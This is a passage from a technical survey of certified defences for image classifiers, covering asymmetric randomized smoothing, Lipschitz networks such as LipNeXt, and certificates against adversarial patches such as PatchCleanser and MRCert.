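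### Different noise for different pixels

All these methods add equally strong noise to every pixel. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) vary the strength between pixels in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, reasoning that some pixels matter more to the classification than others. Their method, UCAN, can choose the strengths with a neural network.

The certificate follows from rescaling. If pixel value i receives noise with standard deviation σᵢ, dividing every value by its own σᵢ turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing with unit noise. The prediction is then stable for every perturbation δ with

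√(Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

This region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions of pixels with more noise and shorter in those with less. The usual ℓ2 radius is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it, which is the smallest σᵢ times Φ⁻¹(p). If one pixel value has σᵢ = 0.25 and all the others have 1.0, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of 0.8, the same as uniform noise at 0.25. Uneven noise can therefore increase the ℓ2 radius only by making the votes more consistent. Like an image-dependent σ, a noise pattern that depends on the image also needs protection against an attacker who tries to change the pattern.

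Hong and colleagues report improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. This is the largest relative gain across MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it doesn't establish how much uneven noise helps on ImageNet. Relative gains can also look dramatic at large radii because the baselines there are so low. For example, going from 5% to 14% of images would be an improvement of 180%.

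## Networks with a limited rate of change

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and runs it on thousands of noisy copies of the image. Another kind of certificate uses the network's weights to limit how fast the class scores can change as the image changes. Given such a limit, a wide enough gap between the two highest scores proves that the prediction is stable. This certificate takes a single run of the network, with no added noise and no failure probability. But this method certifies far fewer ImageNet photographs than smoothing does, and the networks it requires can't start from ordinary pre-trained weights.

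### Turning a score gap into a radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives to the classes for image x. The network has a Lipschitz bound L if, for any two images x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

A perturbation of length r can therefore change the list of scores by a vector of length at most Lr. The attacker does best by splitting that change equally between lowering the top score and raising its rival's. Each then moves by Lr/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 × Lr. The prediction can't change until the gap closes, which gives the certified radius in the form used by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of these networks:

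R = (top score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

For example, suppose a network with L = 1 gives a photograph a score of 2.0 for "otter" and 1.2 for "beaver", the class with the next-highest score. The gap is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.8/1.41 ≈ 0.57. With L = 100, the same scores would certify a radius of only 0.0057. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply L by ten.

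A wide gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself. Brau and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-56 with a Lipschitz network on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's gap is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

Smoothing also produces a Lipschitz bound, but from the noise. If p is the top class's probability under Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹(p) can't change faster than 1/σ. It reaches zero when p is one half, which gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). The bound holds for any base classifier, so smoothing works with any pre-trained model.

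### Why ordinary pre-trained weights don't work

Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network. For a linear layer, the best bound is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. The product is easy to compute, but it is larger than necessary unless each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

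The product of the layers' bounds rarely equals the true bound for the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of a vector and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true bound is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such pairs, the true bound is still 1 but the product is over a million, which would make the certified radius over a million times too small.

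Residual connections also loosen the bound. ResNets and transformers add each block's output to its input, so a block computes x + g(x). If g has a bound of K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this is exact only if both parts point in the same direction, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If K = 1 and the parts are perpendicular, the block stretches by √2 instead of 2. Over 12 blocks, that is a factor of 64 instead of 4,096.

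Orthogonal matrices avoid this looseness. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its bound of 1 is exact in every direction, and the product of many such bounds is still 1. The functions between the layers must not stretch distances either. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, meets this condition but shrinks many distances. Lipschitz networks often use MinMax instead, which sorts the numbers in pairs and so preserves length.

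Ordinary training doesn't produce orthogonal matrices, and replacing the trained matrices with orthogonal ones would change what the network computes. A tighter bound wouldn't be enough either, because ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the training images.

Attention, the operation that lets each part of an image use information from the other parts, is a further obstacle for transformers. It computes its mixing weights from the image and has no finite Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs. BEiT and the CLIP-trained transformer both use it. Hu and colleagues tried replacements for attention with finite bounds, but the resulting networks could be certified on fewer images than convolutional ones. Researchers have therefore trained Lipschitz networks for ImageNet from scratch, controlling the bound throughout training.

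### The first deterministic certificates on ImageNet

Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, with changing co-authors, developed three of the four main Lipschitz networks for ImageNet. In the first, LiResNet, each residual block computes x + Conv(x), where Conv is a single convolution. Both terms are linear, so they merge into one convolution whose Lipschitz bound can be estimated directly, which avoids the looser bound of 1 + K. The non-linear functions come between the blocks. LiResNet's matrices don't have to be orthogonal, because the training loss includes the network's Lipschitz bound and so keeps it small.

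The loss also has to widen the gaps between scores. An earlier version pushed away only the closest rival class. With many classes, the closest rival keeps changing. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images early in training. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that acts on all the wrong classes at once:

−log( exp(F_y) / Σᵢ exp(Fᵢ + εᵢKᵢ) ).

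Here y is the correct class, and Kᵢ bounds how fast the gap between classes y and i can change. The number εᵢ is the radius already certified against class i, capped at the target radius, and it is zero if class i is ahead or is the correct class. Each wrong class thus gets a head start that grows as the network improves, so training first concentrates on getting the label right.

LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255. This radius, about 0.14, is usual for Lipschitz networks but less than a third of the 0.5 common in smoothing papers. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

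Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) then added eight wide, fully connected layers with orthogonal weights to LiResNet in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, and trained the network partly on images from a diffusion model. The resulting network, which later work calls LiResNet++, certified 38.3%.

Lai and colleagues then made the convolutions themselves orthogonal in BRONet, which they introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Its layers are built from matrices of the form

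I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a freely learned matrix. This matrix flips the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. To apply it to a convolution, BRONet uses a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. Its loss puts less pressure on images whose score gap is already wide enough, so that training can concentrate on the others.

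The table includes LipNeXt, the largest of the four. The figures for BRONet come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
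| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

### Scaling to two billion parameters

Earlier networks with orthogonal layers learned unconstrained matrices and converted them into orthogonal ones during training, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, stores orthogonal matrices and keeps them orthogonal during updates.

An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights, which generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies instead. It converts the gradient into a matrix Δ that is skew-symmetric, meaning that Δᵀ = −Δ, and replaces the weight matrix X with

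X exp(Δ), where exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation, and a rotation times an orthogonal matrix is also orthogonal. In two dimensions, Δ contains a single angle, and exp(Δ) rotates the plane by that angle.

Computing the matrix exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of its series are enough. When Δ has a norm below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million.

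Such errors build up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. Every few steps, it also returns to an earlier version of the matrix and applies only half of the rotation accumulated since then, which stabilizes training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by about one percentage point.

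#### Shifts in place of convolutions

The network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions in the image. Convolutions normally do this by taking weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values, so LipNeXt uses plain shifts.

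Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and the same share down, left and right. Leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, and mix the channels again with another orthogonal matrix.
5. Add a learned constant to each channel, and take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

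None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The additions in steps 1 and 5 are the same for every image, so they cancel out when two images are compared. Each block moves information by only one position, but a stack of 32 blocks can move it much further.

LipNeXt, which shifts only some of its channels, certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255. It certified 53.6% without shifts and 67.4% with every channel shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about where features originally were.

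#### What the extra size achieves

With two billion parameters, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. These figures come from two networks, because each has to be trained for a particular radius. The network for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the other.

Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy 8 points higher than earlier networks at radius 1 and about 3 points higher at radius 36/255. At radius 1, they compare their network with only one earlier result, LiResNet's 14.2%. At 36/255, the 3-point gain is over BRONet without generated images. Against BRONet's best result, their network gains only half a point of certified accuracy despite being more than 20 times as large, although its clean accuracy is almost five points higher.

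To study the effect of size, they trained smaller and larger versions on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and certified them at radius 1. With the depth fixed at 32 blocks, they varied the width, the number of channels:

| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

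Each row has about twice as many parameters as the one before, and each doubling adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helps less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6 points. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. This progress is steady but requires large increases in network size. At that rate, ten more doublings, to two trillion parameters, would bring certified accuracy to about 35%.

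LipNeXt trains efficiently for its size. On eight H100 GPUs, an epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LipNeXt can train in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

### Generated images in place of pre-training data

Lipschitz networks can't reuse the weights of a model trained on a larger dataset, but they can train on more images. Since 2023, researchers have generated these extra images with diffusion models trained on the same dataset as the classifier. The generated images serve a similar purpose to pre-training data in smoothing, but they add no new photographs.

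On ImageNet, the BRONet results best isolate the effect of generated images. With the same network, adding these images raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7% and clean accuracy from 49.3% to 52.3%. LiResNet++, trained with two million generated images, gained 3.3 points over LiResNet, but it also had the extra layers.

On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues varied the mixture of real and generated images:

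| Real : generated | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|
| real images only | 69.2% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% |
| generated images only | 75.4% |

Training on generated images alone worked better than training on real images alone. Hu and colleagues think this is because the generated images are easier to classify on average, not because they are of higher quality. A Lipschitz network has limited capacity and uses much of it to memorise unusual photographs and borderline cases. When easy images make these cases rarer, the network can use more of its capacity to move its decision boundary away from typical examples.

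Some outside data influenced these results. A standard classifier, pre-trained on 940 million images, scored how well the generated images fitted their labels, and the worst 20% were discarded. This filtering improved results by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100.

In an October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues conclude that generated data helps but probably can't be scaled indefinitely. They cite Prach and Lampert, who found on CIFAR-10 that each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain of that size needs as many new images as the set already contains. Adversarial training is even harder to scale. The best CIFAR-10 network of that kind used 300 million generated images and withstood attacks on 74% of test images. According to its developers' scaling law, reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take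 roughly a billion times as much computation.

Nobody seems to have measured this curve for certified accuracy on ImageNet. LipNeXt's ImageNet results use no generated images, so it's also unclear whether the gains from its size and from BRONet's extra data would combine. They did on CIFAR-10, where generated images raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%.

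Real photographs from outside ImageNet might help more than generated ones, since they can show things that ImageNet doesn't contain. Hu and colleagues leave it to future work to train LipNeXt on large collections of images and text. Such training would have to start from scratch, because CLIP's published weights don't fit LipNeXt's architecture.

### How far behind smoothing they are

At radius 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, less than half of the 54.3% that DDS reaches with BEiT large. BEiT's extra training data explains little of the difference, because models trained only on ImageNet also outperform LipNeXt at this radius. Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, certifies 37%, and Lei and colleagues' larger rRCM certifies 51.2%.

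Smoothing also certifies more images at small radii. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, a noise-trained ResNet-50 certified 62% of images at radius 0.25, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 0.14. This is probably because a Lipschitz network has to obey its bound for every possible input, including meaningless ones, which restricts what it can learn. The best LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of photographs even when they are unaltered.

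In return, certification is extremely fast. Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per image for DDS. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's whole validation set would take over four months with DDS, compared with less than a minute with LiResNet. The hardware differed, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

A Lipschitz certificate has no failure probability, unlike a smoothing certificate. If L is a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the certified radius always holds.

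In practice, a program computes L and can get it wrong. LiResNet estimates the bounds of its layers with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If the estimate for each of 12 blocks were 1% too low, the radius would be about 13% too large. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, the training framework on which LiResNet builds. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which adversarial examples existed. LipNeXt avoids the power method, but its guarantee depends on how accurately low-precision arithmetic keeps the matrices orthogonal.

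### A certificate built on pre-trained features

In May 2026, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Pennsylvania proposed a way to use pre-trained weights without smoothing, in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. Their method bounds the network's rate of change only near each image. Such a local bound can be far smaller than one that holds everywhere.

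The GENELLIPS method starts from FARE-4, an existing version of CLIP's image encoder fine-tuned to resist attacks. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains a few extra layers that reduce the encoder's output to 128 numbers, the image's features. The training loss encourages the features of each class to form a round cloud, separate from the other classes. Ideally each cloud follows a Gaussian distribution, so that all the classes together form a Gaussian mixture.

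The classifier then fits a Gaussian to each class, with mean μ, covariance matrix Σ and a weight π for how common the class is. For a feature vector z, the score of a class is

−(z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) − log det Σ + 2 log π.

The first term is large and negative when z lies far from the centre of the class, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. The other two terms adjust for the cloud's size and the class's frequency. This classifier is called quadratic discriminant analysis.

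The classifier's decision boundaries have simple formulas, so the certificate can use geometry instead of votes. If two classes are equally common and their features form round clouds of equal size, the boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Suppose the centres are 6 units apart and the image's feature vector z lies on the line between them, 2 units from the centre of its own class. Then z is 1 unit from the boundary. The method divides this distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz bound to convert it into a distance in pixel space. If the encoder stretches distances near the image by at most a factor of 2, the certified radius is 0.5.

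Emmanouilidis and colleagues also analyse the case where the features only roughly follow a Gaussian mixture. If the features' distribution differs from the mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than it would be for the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 could therefore lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. As evidence for the assumption, they report that the features of every ImageNet class passed a standard test of normality, but passing such a test doesn't limit ε.

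The distance from z to the decision boundary is the same whether or not the features are Gaussian. Assuming they are Gaussian helps predict how many images will get a useful radius, but whether each radius is valid depends on the encoder's local Lipschitz bound.

That bound is the weak point, because GENELLIPS estimates it with a method called CLEVER. CLEVER measures the network's gradient at random points near the image and uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate to the steepest slope. GENELLIPS therefore still needs sampling, though not smoothing's majority vote over noisy copies, and unlike smoothing it states no probability that the resulting radius is valid. If the true slope is 25% steeper than the estimate, a reported radius of 1.0 should be 0.8.

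On ImageNet, GENELLIPS reaches 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. The result at radius 1 is twice LipNeXt's, but it depends on an estimated bound, so it isn't a certified accuracy in the same sense. GENELLIPS trails DDS by almost 9 points at radius 1 and leads it by less than 2 at radius 2. The comparison lists DensePure at 67.0% and 42.2%, far above what Lei and colleagues measured for it with a smaller classifier. The comparison omits DiffSmooth and FT-CADIS, which both certify at least 60% at radius 1.

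In tests by Emmanouilidis and colleagues, GENELLIPS took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 25.6 for DDS and 36.5 for DensePure. It was only about 10% faster than ordinary randomized smoothing, which took 3.0 minutes and has a known error probability. Lei and colleagues measured a much shorter time for DDS, so the advantage over DDS may be smaller than these figures suggest. Most of GENELLIPS's running time probably goes to estimating the Lipschitz bound, since the encoder has to classify each image only once.

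## Certificates against patches with pre-trained vision transformers

The certificates in the previous sections cover perturbations of limited total size, which may extend over the whole image. In a patch attack, the attacker instead chooses one small region and can set its pixels to any values, but cannot change the rest of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) treats this as a real-world threat because an attacker can print a patch and stick it on an object.

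An ℓ2 certificate gives almost no protection against patches. A common ImageNet test uses a square patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image, which is 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 color values. Turning a black square of this size white is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √3,072 ≈ 55, but the certified radii in earlier sections rarely exceed 3. A perturbation of norm 3, spread evenly over the square, changes each value by only about 14 brightness levels.

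A patch attack changes only one region of the image, which makes a different kind of proof possible. If a defence hides the part of the image that contains the patch, only original pixels remain, so the patch's content doesn't matter. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence has to work for every position. A 32 × 32 patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions, and a small set of strips or masks can account for all of them. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence labels correctly no matter where the attacker puts a patch of the stated size or what the patch shows. These certificates involve no random sampling, so they have no failure probability.

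### Voting over narrow strips

Gaussian smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, while derandomized smoothing uses copies that are black except for a narrow vertical strip. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) uses strips 19 pixels wide. One strip starts at each of the image's 224 columns, wrapping around at the edge, so the base classifier casts 224 votes.

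A patch can change only the votes of strips that it touches. A patch m pixels wide touches at most

Δ = m + b − 1

strips of width b, which is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 in this case. At worst, all 50 strips had voted for the winning class and the attacker moves every one of those votes to the runner-up. The winner's lead then shrinks by 100, so the prediction is safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ = 100. For example, 170 votes for "teapot" and 40 for "kettle" give a lead of 130 and a certificate. With 140 votes against 50, the lead is 90 and there is no certificate, although the vote isn't close.

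The base classifier has to recognise the object from about 8% of the picture, and vision transformers are well suited to this. They cut the image into squares, here 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position, so the network can work with any subset of the tokens. Salman and colleagues dropped the tokens of all-black squares, which leaves 28 or 42 of the 196. Attention lets the remaining tokens share information in every layer. A convolutional network has to process the black pixels too, and it needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

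To compare the two kinds of network, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned published models, pre-trained on ImageNet, on images reduced to single strips:

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 32 × 32 patch | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
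| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |

The transformers have certified accuracy 10 to 13 points higher than the convolutional networks they are paired with, and they run 11 to 22 times faster. On ordinary images without smoothing, they are only 3 or 4 points more accurate, so most of the advantage in certified accuracy comes from handling masked images better.

Part of the accuracy gap comes from strip width. When Salman and colleagues trained and certified the ResNet-50 with strips 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy against 32 × 32 patches rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained only about one point from wider strips, so its lead over the ResNet-50 fell to 6 points.

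For the larger transformer, ViT-B, using 37-pixel strips only at test time raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy at 38.2%. With 19-pixel strips, using only every tenth strip made ViT-B ten times faster and lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points. It then took about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50.

Strip smoothing has improved little since. In a comparison in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the best strip-smoothing method, ViP, reaches 41.4% against 32 × 32 patches.

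### Hiding the patch with masks

PatchCleanser hides a small part of the image and gives the classifier the rest. The method works with any classifier.

The first step is to construct a set of square masks such that at least one of them completely hides any possible patch. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, Xiang and colleagues use

distance between masks: s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

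mask width: p + s − 1.

A patch that extends past the right edge of one mask starts at or to the right of the next mask's left edge, so no patch can lie across the two without being fully covered by one of them. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart, with the last one shifted slightly to fit the image. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

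To classify an image, PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the majority label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time.
3. If all these two-mask labels match the label from the first mask alone, return that label. Otherwise discard it and try the next dissenting mask.
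4. If every dissenting label has been discarded, return the majority label.

PatchCleanser certifies a clean test image by classifying it under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, this gives 666 masked images. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label.

#### An example with four masks

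Suppose an image is 12 columns wide and the patch covers two adjacent columns. Four masks hide columns 1–4, 4–7, 7–10 and 9–12, so any two adjacent columns fit inside at least one mask. The image shows a dog, and the classifier predicts "dog" under each mask and each pair of masks, so the image has a certificate.

An attacker puts a patch on columns 5 and 6. Only B hides it completely. With B applied, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so the answer is still "dog". The attacker may be able to choose the other three answers. Suppose they are "fox" under A and "cat" under C and D. "Cat" then has the most votes, so a simple majority vote would be wrong.

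The second round tests the two dissenting labels. With A in place, adding B hides the patch and gives "dog". This contradicts "fox", so PatchCleanser discards "fox". With B in place, the patch is already hidden, and the certificate guarantees "dog" whichever mask comes second, so PatchCleanser returns "dog".

The attacker can't do better with other answers. The first round can't be unanimously wrong, because B always gives "dog". A wrong dissenting label can't survive the second round, because adding B always changes the prediction to "dog". If "dog" is a dissenting label, it survives, so the majority label is returned by default only when it is "dog". The same argument works for any number of masks and any patch position, with B replaced by whichever mask hides the patch.

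### How much the pre-trained classifier matters

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with three pre-trained classifiers. The third, ResMLP, processes squares of the image like a transformer but without attention. They trained all three with Cutout, which hides random squares of the training images, in this case two of 128 × 128 pixels. The patch sizes in the table are shares of the image's pixels.

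| Classifier | Accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy, 2% patch setting | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

With a 2% patch, replacing the ResNet with the transformer adds 9 points of certified accuracy, although the transformer is only 2.5 points more accurate without a defence. ResMLP is less accurate than the ResNet on ordinary images but has slightly higher certified accuracy with 2% and 3% patches. How well a model tolerates missing image regions seems to matter more here than its ordinary accuracy. The comparison changes the architecture and the pre-trained weights together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pre-training.

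The choice of defence matters even more than the choice of classifier. Against the same 2% patch, strip smoothing with ViT-B certified 38.3% of images, 24 percentage points fewer than PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16. This is probably because PatchCleanser leaves at least 83% of the image visible to the classifier even with two masks, whereas a single strip leaves 8%.

Neither group tested a network as large as the BEiT large model used in DDS. More suitable training has helped somewhat. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision transformer certifies 64.9% of images against a 2% patch when trained with greedy Cutout, which picks masks that are difficult for the classifier. Such training matters much more for other tasks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that double masking fails on traffic signs unless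 the classifier is trained on images covered by the defence's own pairs of masks.

### Larger patches, more patches and other shapes

PatchCleanser's certificate assumes a patch size. Overestimating the size is safe but lowers certified accuracy, while a patch larger than assumed may not fit under any mask. With 36 masks and ViT-B/16, certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch (8% of the image) and to 20.5% for a 112 × 112 patch (a quarter of the image).

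The defence can handle other shapes if the mask set covers them. Xiang and colleagues showed that six rectangles are enough to cover every rectangular patch with at most 1% of the pixels. On 500 images, certified accuracy against all these shapes was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square alone. Two 1% squares are harder to defend against than one 2% square (45.8% versus 63.2%), because certifying against two patches requires checking combinations of four masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

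### Cheaper variants and a doubtful record

PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16 and 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image on average. Using fewer, larger masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 62.2% to 44.3% on the 5,000 images tested. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE, a later masking defence designed for efficiency, reached 53.4% certified accuracy against 32 × 32 patches and 81.4% clean accuracy.

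*CertMask* reports a much higher figure, 75.5% with ViT-B/16 against a 2% patch, using only one round of masking. It arranges its masks so that six of them hide any given patch. If the labels disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

The proofs in *CertMask* cover the placement of the masks but not this rule for choosing the label, which can fail. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires 1,176 masks. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the correct label, "dog". If the patch produces "dog" under one more mask and "cat" under the other 1,169, no label appears exactly six times and the method returns "cat". The proofs don't rule this out, so the 75.5% isn't a certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, a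 defence that only detects patches and needs correct labels only under single masks.

CertMask's claimed reduction in computation is doubtful too. It runs the classifier 1,176 times for every image, while PatchCleanser needs 36 runs when the first-round predictions agree, as they usually do on clean images, and at most 1,296 otherwise. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that CertMask's runs grow in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with its square, but PatchCleanser starts with far fewer masks.

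### Certifying an image that already contains a patch

PatchCleanser's certification starts from a clean image, but in deployment the image may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual check then fails whenever the attack has changed the classifier's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the masked copies can't all have the same label as the patched image. If the clean image had a certificate, PatchCleanser still returns the correct label, but the user can't tell that it is guaranteed.

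MRCert addresses this by using up to four masks at once. If the image appears to contain a patch, the method looks for a mask under which the label stays the same whichever three masks it adds. If it finds one, the label it returns is guaranteed to match the label for the clean image, provided the input contains at most one patch of the assumed size.

This stronger guarantee is hard to obtain. With a vision transformer, MRCert certifies 57.8% of clean ImageNet images against 16 × 16 patches and 39.5% against 32 × 32 patches. The shares that would remain certifiable after any such attack are 38.7% and 15.6%, respectively. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image, far less than DDS needs for an ℓ2 certificate.

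## What the certified percentages guarantee and what they cost

DDS with BEiT large certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. How much protection this gives depends on how much a change of that size can alter an image and on whether attackers stay within that limit.

### How small a change of 0.5 is

A perturbation of norm 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each number by 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, or about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so an attacker who has to save the picture can't make that change. The attacker could instead use the same norm to change about 16,000 of the numbers, roughly one in nine, by one step each.

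Some simple changes to a picture are far larger:

| Change | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| Round every number to a whole brightness step | about 0.44 |
| Change every number by one step | 1.5 |
| Brighten the whole picture by 1% of the brightness range | 3.9 |
| Change every number by four steps | 6.1 |
| Move a black-and-white vertical edge sideways by one pixel | 26 |

An undefended classifier often has near-zero accuracy against attacks of radius 0.5, so the guarantee rules out attacks that would otherwise work. Such attacks are barely larger than the rounding error from storing the image in a file. Rounding error rarely changes a classifier's prediction because its direction is random, while an attacker chooses the direction that does the most harm.

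A 1% change in brightness exceeds every radius in the usual ImageNet tables. A smoothed classifier will probably still recognise the picture, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. The certificate also doesn't cover small shifts and rotations, as Cullen and colleagues point out, or the patch attacks described in the previous section.

The guarantee also depends on how we measure the attack. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion between norms. If the attacker's limit is the largest change to any single number, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 shrinks by a factor of √150,528 ≈ 388, to a third of a brightness step. If the limit is the sum of all the changes, the radius stays at 0.5, enough to change one number by half its range.

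### The dispute over norm-based certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so they conclude that we can't tell from a certificate whether an attack has taken place. Certificates can even help attackers, because someone who knows an image's certified radius knows that no adversarial example lies within it and can search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore want developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

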